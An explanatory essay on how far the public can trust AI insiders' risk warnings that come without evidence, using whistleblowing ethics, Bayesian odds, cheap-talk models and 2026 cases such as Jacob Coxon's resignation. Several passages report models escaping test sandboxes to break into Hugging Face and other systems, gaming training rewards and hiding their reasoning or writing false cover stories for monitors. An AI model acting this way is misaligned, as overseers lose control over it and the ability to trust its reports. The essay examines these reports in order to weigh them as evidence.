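# How credible are warnings about AI risk that cannot show their evidence?

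## What is a warning that cannot show its evidence?

An unverifiable warning is one whose supporting evidence the audience cannot inspect, for whatever reason. In artificial intelligence (AI), such warnings come mostly from insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors of an AI company who have seen what outsiders cannot. Some are narrow, such as a complaint that a company skipped a safety test. Others are very broad. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, for example, he warned that AI could kill all humans. In either case, the public, journalists and legislators have to decide how far to believe the warning without seeing the evidence.

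People who hear such a warning cannot easily find the information elsewhere, because AI companies hold most of it. A handful of firms build the most capable systems, called frontier models, and largely choose what to publish about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found systemic opacity across the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which outsiders know too little. Bullock and Arnold write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the only people who know enough to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped create it. If that is right, a listener who ignores everyone without publishable proof will ignore some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

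### The insider's dilemma

An insider who gives details may break a contract, reveal a trade secret to a competitor or teach somebody how to do damage, but a warning without details sounds much like one from a person who has none.

In May 2024, as Bullock and Arnold recount, news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, meaning shares they already owned. Anyone who signed would have had to avoid criticising the company indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose them did not change, and the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the suit might fail.

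Some people speak publicly despite the legal risk. Christopher Wylie, formerly of Cambridge Analytica, told the press about the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles for targeted political advertising. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes him as one of the first, and one of the few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for violating a nondisclosure agreement, and credits him with triggering a series of federal inquiries.

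Fear of a lawsuit is probably only part of why insiders withhold details. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, treats a confidentiality agreement as a promise, and one that companies often have good reason to ask for. A person can be right to break a promise and still owe somebody an apology or compensation afterwards, which she calls "moral residue". An insider might therefore feel morally bound by the agreement and decide that a general warning would keep the promise but a specific one would break it. Listeners would be wrong to treat every missing detail as a sign that the warning had no basis.

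### Why the evidence is missing

A speaker may be unable to show the evidence behind a warning because a contract or trade secrecy forbids it, because publishing it would do harm, or because no document exists. Each obstacle has a different remedy, so it helps to ask which one applies.

A warning that a model will help with cyberattacks is most convincing when it includes the exact method for getting that help, but an attacker could use the same method. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should disclose about models they use in-house, addresses a similar problem with evidence about a company's defences against its own rogue employees. It would have developers send most of that evidence to regulators in confidence, since a malicious insider could exploit a detailed account of the defences. It still insists that developers report on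 the subject, because they admit that they cannot yet stop the most sophisticated insiders. The danger of revealing the details is therefore a reason to withhold them, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a weakness exists.

When a company withholds a detail, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the detail is dangerous or only commercially valuable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that AI companies publish, quotes Microsoft's commitment to share information about its models' risks while taking care to "minimize information hazards" and "protect commercially sensitive information". Both aims are reasonable, but a reader who finds a gap in what Microsoft publishes cannot tell which one explains it. The distinction matters because a company can choose to reveal its own trade secrets, but its consent does not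 make a recipe for an attack safe to publish.

Other warnings have no document behind them. An insider may have heard a senior colleague admit something over lunch. The warning may also rest on tacit judgement, such as a sense, formed over years of working with these systems, that the people in charge of safety are falling behind. Or it may be a forecast. Releasing these speakers from every contract would change very little, because they would still have no document to hand over.

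A forecast can still be evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that sound policy should draw on prediction as well as observed harms, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. They suggest modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Each of these gives other people something to check, such as an assumption, a choice of comparison or a test they can repeat. A hunch doesn't, unless the person who has it writes down their reasoning. An insider with no documents can still do this, and a listener can fairly ask them to.

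### Four kinds of claim

Warnings also differ in what they assert. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case that illustrates most of these differences. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal evaluation shows that, after some jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), it will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could easily get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee who knew this could make at least four different claims.

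| Kind of claim | What the employee might say | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company misconduct | The company misreported its safety test | Compare the internal record with the public statement |
| What a system can do | The model can carry out serious cyberattacks | Run the test again |
| What insiders privately believe | Most of my colleagues expect the safeguards to fail | Ask the colleagues, in conditions where they can answer freely |
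| What will happen | Somebody will use this model to cripple a power grid | Examine the reasoning now, or wait |

Claims of misconduct are usually the easiest to settle, because they concern past events that tend to leave records. The misconduct need not be illegal. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether their imaginary company has broken any law, and the employees who signed the 2024 open letter on a "right to warn" objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

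A claim about what a system can do can be checked without the original records, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. But access is hard to get, and the company may change the model or its safeguards between the warning and the check. If a sceptic then finds no problem, the warning may still have been true when it was made.

Claims about what insiders privately believe are easy to misread as claims about the risk itself. Even if a survey established that 70% of a company's safety staff expected its safeguards to fail, the safeguards might still hold. The survey would be some evidence about the safeguards, since the staff know them well, but the listener would still have to ask how the staff had formed their opinion.

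A forecast is the hardest kind of warning to check while checking would still help. Even the outcome may not settle whether it was right, because a decade without a catastrophe does not refute someone who put the chance of one at 20%. Forecasts may also have the least legal protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2025, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but Bullock and Arnold expected that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms.

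Speakers often combine several of these claims, moving within a sentence or two from what a company did to what will happen in the future. Proof of the company's conduct then makes the prediction seem better supported than it is. If documents show that a company misreported one test, listeners should trust its next report less and may reasonably worry more about its products, but the documents don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

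### Sincere, informed and right

A listener has to ask whether the speaker believes the warning (sincerity), whether the speaker was in a position to know, and whether the warning is true (accuracy). People arguing publicly about insiders tend to confuse sincerity with accuracy, so they treat evidence of honesty as evidence of danger. But an honest engineer can misread a test, and someone who doesn't believe the warning but wants to embarrass a former employer can happen to be right.

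People who design whistleblower protections have had to separate good faith from accuracy. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommends that member states treat whistleblowers as acting in good faith if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if it later turns out to be false. This rule makes sense for protecting people, because employees who had to guarantee the truth of their reports would mostly stay silent, but a speaker can meet it and still be mistaken. *The Sound of Silence*, a review of whistleblowing studies by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, describes the line between a proper disclosure and an exaggerated one as thin and fuzzy, and notes that people draw it partly by the whistleblower's apparent motive. The review then assumes for its own purposes that every complaint is warranted, which a listener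 judging a particular complaint cannot do.

Whether the person giving a warning is in a position to know is a separate question. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, found that over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. This is unsurprising, since outsiders rarely see enough to report anything, and the figure doesn't measure how often insiders are wrong. What an insider can know also depends on the claim. Somebody who ran a safety test knows how it came out, but may know little about what the board did with the result. Working inside an AI company helps with some of the inputs to a forecast of what AI will do to the world in ten years, such as how fast unreleased systems are improving, but much less with the rest. Bommasani and colleagues observe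 that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms from AI, so some sincere and well-placed people must be putting it considerably too high or too low.

### Putting a number on it

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a warning should change the mind of a listener who can verify none of this. The method is easiest to follow in odds. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real holds odds of 1 to 9, or one case in which it is real for every nine in which it is not. Suppose an insider then warns of the danger, and that an insider in this position would do so with probability 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. (These percentages are made up for illustration.) The warning is then three times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio.

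To update, the listener multiplies the old odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 9) × 3 = 3 to 9, or 1 to 3

Odds of 1 to 3 equal a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such situations, the danger is real in 10, and insiders warn in 6 of those. The danger is not real in the other 90, and insiders warn in 18 of those. That makes 24 warnings, of which 6, or 25%, are true.

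The warning has raised the listener's probability of danger from 10% to 25%, so it is still more likely than not that there is no danger. A listener who stays at 10% has made a mistake, and so has one who treats the warning as settling the question. If the insider could show the test records, and such records were 30 times as probable if the danger were real than if it were not, the same listener would go from 10% to about 77%. The gap between 25% and 77% is one way to measure how much weaker a warning is when its evidence stays hidden.

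The ratio depends heavily on the 20% chance of a warning when there is no danger, and the listener's questions about the speaker bear on that figure. Some of these false warnings come from people who believe what they say and are mistaken, and the rest come from people who do not believe it and have some other reason to say it. Suppose that insincere warnings account for 5 of the 20 points, and that everyone who warns of a real danger is sincere. A listener who became certain that the speaker was sincere could remove those 5 points. The ratio would rise from 3 to 4 (60 divided by 15), and the probability of danger from 25% to about 31%. Proof of sincerity adds only about six points in this example because most of the false warnings are sincere.

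An insider's silence is also evidence. On the same figures, an insider stays silent with probability 40% if the danger is real and 80% if it is not. Silence is therefore half as likely when there is a danger, and a listener who hears nothing should lower their estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 5%. This assumes that insiders are free to speak. If contracts keep nearly everyone quiet whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should hardly change.

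### De George's conditions

Business ethicists have asked when an employee ought to go public, and the best-known answer is Richard De George's. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) reproduces his wording, which concerns engineers and other workers in large corporations who have information about the safety of a product. They may go public if the harm is serious and considerable, they have told their superiors, and, getting no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company up to the board of directors. They have a duty to do so only if they also have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong, and there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

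An insider whose warning rests on a conversation, a judgement or a forecast clearly fails the condition about documents. It is less clear whether an insider who has documents but withholds them also fails. Read literally, De George's condition requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and a memo in a locked drawer might meet it. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, loosens the wording further, to evidence that the employee "has (or has accessible)". This insider may well have met the condition, but the audience cannot distinguish them from an insider with no memo, because no impartial observer has seen it.

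In the wording that Lee quotes, someone who fails to meet the condition has no duty to speak but is still permitted to. Novakovic's summary instead lists documented evidence among the conditions for being permitted to blow the whistle at all, which would mean that an AI researcher with a well-founded fear but no documents ought to keep quiet. The stricter reading has some merit because, as TU Delft notes, unjustified whistleblowing can harm the organisation. But De George was writing about products, where an engineer can often point to a test report or a design drawing. He probably did not mean to silence people whose field has not yet worked out what a convincing test would be.

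Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, rejects the standard theory. He argues that it does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers and that the exceptions "seem to swamp the rule". Whistleblowers usually suffer heavily, often there is no harm left to prevent, and when there is, they often fail to prevent it. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified before the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. The shuttle had already been lost, so his testimony could not save it, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower.

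Davis bases the duty to disclose wrongdoing on complicity rather than harm. As Jing summarises his view in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if doing so lets them avoid being party to it, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing. The duty starts from what the employee believes the firm is doing and no longer requires evidence that would persuade a stranger. An AI researcher who thinks her work is feeding a reckless project would have a reason to speak even if she could prove nothing. Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misread both the theory and his model cases, including Challenger.

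That dispute is about what the speaker should do. Whoever is right, Davis's answer might leave listeners slightly worse off. If more insiders spoke up on belief alone, there would be more true warnings but also more mistaken ones. Suppose the chance of a warning rose from 60% to 90% where the danger was real, and from 20% to 45% where it was not. Fewer real dangers would go unreported, but the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 2. A listener who had thought the danger 10% likely would put it at 18% after hearing a warning, instead of 25%.

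## What happened to the insider warnings of 2026?

Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI gave several public warnings in 2026, and the responses varied widely. Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter in February drew a good deal of mockery and, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, roughly a million views. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September came with hardly more detail, but it drew over 100 million views within days and a reply from his chief executive. In November more than two dozen unnamed people spoke to a reporter, and in December another former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, published a letter. These cases can be compared by what the speakers claimed, showed and gave up, how people responded, and what anyone later confirmed.

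### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. He posted his letter to colleagues on X on 9 February, his last day, and then republished it on his own site as *Why I Left Anthropic*. Much of it is thanks and a list of his work there, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He then wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises".

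Only one passage of the letter concerns Anthropic's conduct. Sharma said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people in the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said much the same of himself and of society. He didn't say which pressures he meant, who had applied them or whether anyone had given in. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) called the letter a moral resignation rather than a whistleblower document, which seems right, since he hardly accused anyone.

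The most concrete part of the letter is a footnote, where Sharma wrote that he had discussed these pressures in two papers for colleagues. He called the first *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the second had the title *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He said he would have liked to share both, but confidentiality agreements with the company prevented him. The titles are still useful because a regulator or a journalist can ask for a document by name, and Anthropic could release it. The titles alone don't show whether he was reporting failures or proposing improvements. Elsewhere in the letter he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency, so the second document may describe a project that the company welcomed.

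Reporters mostly noticed the letter's vagueness. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called it cryptic and "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the footnotes and closing poem, and speculated without evidence about whether Sharma's stock had just vested. Sharma gave up a senior job and said he hoped to study poetry, but he did not mention equity. He then announced a period of silence, which delayed any clarification of what he had meant.

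### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September in a thread of seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.) In an interview published in the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said that many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the period ahead.

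The most quoted claim in the thread was that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as careful. He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

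Coxon published no documents, and the main incident he cited was already public. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, he told *Wired* that events such as July's breach of the AI company Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak. In that breach, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Coxon added one observation of his own, which anyone with access to the models could check. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that models know when somebody is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

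In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. So when he said that neither company was acting responsibly, he meant that racing to build such systems was irresponsible in itself and, at least in Anthropic's case, was not hinting at a breach he had witnessed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes a similar point, that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but never called it fake.

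### The demand for receipts

Journalists soon complained that Coxon had offered no proof. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted "receipts": screenshots, emails, or an example of leaders ignoring a warning sign. She wrote that Coxon named no project to shut down and no executive who should resign, so the public and regulators had nothing to act on. She also quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected terrible policy to result. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing non-public about their practices.

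Krietzberg's description is accurate, and Coxon's interview with Axios supports it. But the interview also weakens Lorenz's demand for proof of specific instances of negligence. Coxon said he had not seen safety compromised at Anthropic, so by his account he had no such proof to withhold. His remark did not cover OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years. A listener could fairly ask what, if anything, he had seen there and whether an agreement stopped him from saying.

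Forlini also complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. This is partly unfair. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Coxon's sixth post, in which he wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The proposal is drastic and briefly stated, but legislators could act on it. Whether the danger is real also doesn't depend on whether he offered a remedy.

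Forlini nevertheless saw some value in the vagueness. She suggested that when a well-known warning comes without much detail, other researchers may find it easier to speak because they won't feel they have to prove a case first. Two reports offer some support for this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, who went public on the same night, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that his warning prompted others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to join in. Some of them might have spoken anyway, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a public letter in July asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development. A lower burden of proof also makes it easier for people who are mistaken to speak.

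Others doubted the forecast itself. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. The article also credits Marcus with the objection that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields they imagine it will come from. Coxon's work on pretraining, for example, would not have taught him how hard it is to kill everyone with a pathogen.

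Security specialists disagreed about the public incidents too. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had generally been security incidents, which better security practices could address, though he conceded that alignment (getting AI systems' aims to match what people want) looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was more worried, because she thought thousands of agents working together would eventually find a way through. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It first attributed the incidents more to operational failures than to alignment failures, but after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own recklessness. They all had largely the same published evidence and still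 disagreed about what it meant, so publishing the evidence for Coxon's forecast would probably not have been enough to settle the argument over it.

### Questions about Coxon himself

Some critics asked for evidence, and others investigated Coxon himself. Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, gathered most of the accusations. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Three well-known advocates of AI regulation shared his thread within 15 minutes. In 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. One researcher at a conservative think tank called the thread the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to win support for regulation. The Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming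 forward, and Coxon answered, "Not at all."

The newspaper interview shows that Coxon planned his announcement. According to paddo, the interview went online 18 minutes before his first post, which looks like an ordinary press embargo. The quick reposts are weaker evidence of coordination, since people who campaign on AI risk all day would notice and share such a thread early. Townhall itself conceded that none of this necessarily disproved his claims, and whether a speaker's motives can discredit a warning is a separate question.

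His length of employment matters more directly, because it limits what he could have seen. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Townhall put it at less than two, and paddo cites a report that he joined in July. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) includes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". This dispute is far easier to resolve than anything Coxon said about extinction, because Anthropic could confirm his start date. On any of these figures, he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, so a phrase like "three years at both" could easily mislead a reader.

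The dispute doesn't affect Coxon's statement that he left with no Anthropic equity, because employees had to stay for six months before any of it vested. Forlini wrote that he gave up his shares, but strictly he gave up the prospect of receiving them. Axios contrasted him with earlier researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI. In November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably the OpenAI shares.

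### What his colleagues said

Coxon's case stood out because people who still worked at Anthropic responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that staff did believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Lichtenberg reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nolan and The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quote Hubinger and Marks at some length. Comparing those quotes with Coxon's thread shows that Hubinger and Marks confirmed some of his claims but not others.

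| What Coxon claimed | What Hubinger and Marks said |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Both agreed, and Hubinger put the chance above 10% |
| It could happen by the end of the decade | Marks said it could happen in the next few years; Hubinger's figure was for the next ten |
| Senior people are more afraid than they sound in the press | Marks said that concern generally rises with seniority |
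| Companies race because they distrust their rivals | Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" |

The difference over dates is easy to miss. "By the end of the decade" means by about 2030, while "within the next decade" means by 2036. Hubinger could agree with Coxon about the danger and still expect it considerably later. He was more generous than Coxon about the companies' conduct, but he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". A listener might find that admission more alarming than any of the general statements.

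That admission was the closest anyone in the episode came to disclosing something about the company's work, and it came from the person best placed to make it. The 10% figure, by contrast, was a personal estimate rather than a company forecast or a measurement, as The Next Web observed, and many serious researchers put it far lower. Hubinger's agreement is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' fears honestly, but its value as evidence of the danger itself depends on whether the two men reached their views separately.

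The fears were not new either. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Co-founders of Anthropic signed the July letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published his own call for caution two days before Coxon resigned. A listener who already knew this learned fairly little from hearing that insiders were worried. Coxon's claim that they were more worried than they let on was newer, but Marks's remark about seniority supports it only indirectly.

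Lichtenberg and paddo disagree about why the thread spread so far. According to paddo, it spread mainly because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen than in February because it was already angry about data centres. Both could be right. Lichtenberg adds that beliefs can spread because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma.

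### Dario Amodei's reply

As a company, Anthropic said little. Huamani (2026) got no immediate comment from Anthropic or OpenAI for *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised two of Coxon's concerns, AI systems that improve themselves and the Hugging Face breach. The next day, paddo reports, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Chief executives rarely say this about someone who has just accused their company of gambling with people's lives.

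But the sentence doesn't specify what Amodei agreed with. Judging by the essay, he agreed with Coxon about the danger more than the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing the frontier "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to private companies deciding such things on their own, but as paddo reads the essay, Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Still, paddo goes too far in concluding from this that the two men never disagreed about the facts. Whether Anthropic was acting responsibly is partly a factual question, and Amodei did not concede it.

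Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that he had started drafting it before Coxon resigned. By October, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that development needed to slow down, according to KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026). They said so after Coxon's warning, but also after a summer of break-ins by their own models, so it is hard to know how much his warning influenced them.

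### The Axios report of 24 November

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

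Her sources also said that rapid advances in reasoning had made the models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Part of the problem was reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting around a safety rule. Researchers had also relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a monitor could spot a dangerous plan. But the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the monitors.

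If true, that last claim is very serious, and a test could confirm it. Mills's article includes no such test, results or internal documents, and it doesn't name the models concerned. It does cite events that were already public, including the Hugging Face breach and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, which an Anthropic mathematician had presented using an unreleased version of Claude. These events show that unreleased models are very capable and that some have escaped their tests, but not that the newest ones are beyond control.

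The number of sources is also weaker evidence of how many employees were worried than it seems. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many sources held each view. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. The headline, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", was stronger than the article, since some of the sources expected a fix. The one researcher she quotes at any length argued that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models will be able to trick people. Someone could believe that without having seen anything alarming in a test.

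Anonymity protected the sources from the treatment Coxon had received, but it also kept readers from finding out how long a source had worked at a company, whether they had run the tests or only heard about them, or how many shares they owned. Mills presumably knew some of this, so her readers had to rely on her judgement as well as her sources' honesty.

Neither company disputed the account in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. These replies make it more believable that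 the problem is real and that staff are arguing about it. They don't confirm that the models hide their reasoning or that most staff doubt the models can be released. A company's press office also has good reason not to argue with its own employees about safety in public.

The report's reception was mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* repeated the claims with some caution and noted that Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. One commenter suspected an effort to keep prices up. The prospectus only modestly supports the sources' claims, because companies selling shares have to disclose their risks and gain little by leaving one out.

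### Shaya Zarkesh and the public record

Zarkesh's letter of 1 December came months after Zarkesh had left Anthropic. A former employee's first-hand knowledge ends at departure, and it may soon be out of date because companies replace their best models every few months. But the delay also gives listeners time to see whether the company behaved as a former employee would lead them to expect.

By December there was a long record of Anthropic's behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange covering much of it between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and had dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress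 that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, a claim it later walked back, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and accepting a clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

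Anthropic abandoned the commitment in February, the same month Sharma wrote in his letter about pressures to set aside what matters most. He may well have had the change in mind, but he never said so, and his remark was general enough to fit almost any compromise a company might make, so the change doesn't prove him right. If he had written that Anthropic was about to drop a particular promise, the new policy would have confirmed it within weeks.

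### Which warnings colleagues could confirm

Coxon's warning was mainly a report of what people believed, together with a forecast, which made it easier for colleagues to support than the other warnings. Hubinger was free to share his own opinion, and he could say that he feared for humanity without revealing a test result or a trade secret. He and Marks could confirm the report of beliefs within a day, under their own names and while still working at Anthropic. Nobody could confirm the forecast in the same way, and Hubinger and Marks's agreement left it about as uncertain as before.

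Sharma's colleagues were in a harder position, because they could not have confirmed what he wrote in his two documents without describing them, and the confidentiality agreements that bound him presumably bound them too. The same goes for the people who spoke to Mills. If one of them had said publicly that a particular model faked its reasoning in a particular test, a colleague could not have confirmed it without disclosing the result.

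## Why does a claim that nobody can check tell a listener so little?

Hubinger and Marks put their names behind Coxon's account, but a listener outside the company still had only statements to go on. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. Coxon's thread comes close, because anyone could have typed its seven posts. He did give something up by leaving his job, but what that proves is a separate question.

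A claim can be worth listening to even if making it doesn't directly change what anyone gains or loses. Economists call such claims cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that listeners act on what they hear, so a speaker who will suffer from the listener's mistakes has a reason to be truthful. They disagree both with economists who thought cheap talk is never credible and with those who assumed it leads people to efficient outcomes.

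In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, a company called Rayco wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If the wrong job would bore or overwhelm her, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, so she wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim even when it is true. They call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

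An engineer who tells a colleague that a test server is leaking data is like Sally in the first case, because neither the engineer nor the colleague gains from a false alarm. Someone who wants AI development stopped however small the risk is like Sally in the second case, and their warning is uninformative even if it is right. Most insiders probably fall between the two, wanting somewhat more caution than the public would choose but not a panic over nothing.

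### How much a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker in this middle position can convey. In the usual textbook version of the model, a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the listener starts out thinking every value equally likely. The listener, say a legislator, chooses how strongly to respond on the same scale and wants the response to match the danger. The speaker, an insider, knows the danger exactly but wants a response 0.1 higher than the listener does, and both know about this difference. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they wanted, so large mistakes hurt much more than small ones.

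The insider can't credibly name an exact figure. If the danger were 0.5, she would say 0.6, and if the legislator learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.7. But she could still be credible with a less precise message, because, as Farrell and Rabin explain, a message can be meaningful without having a precise meaning. If the legislator only ever draws one of a few conclusions from what she says, the smallest exaggeration open to her may be larger than she wants, so she may prefer to tell the truth.

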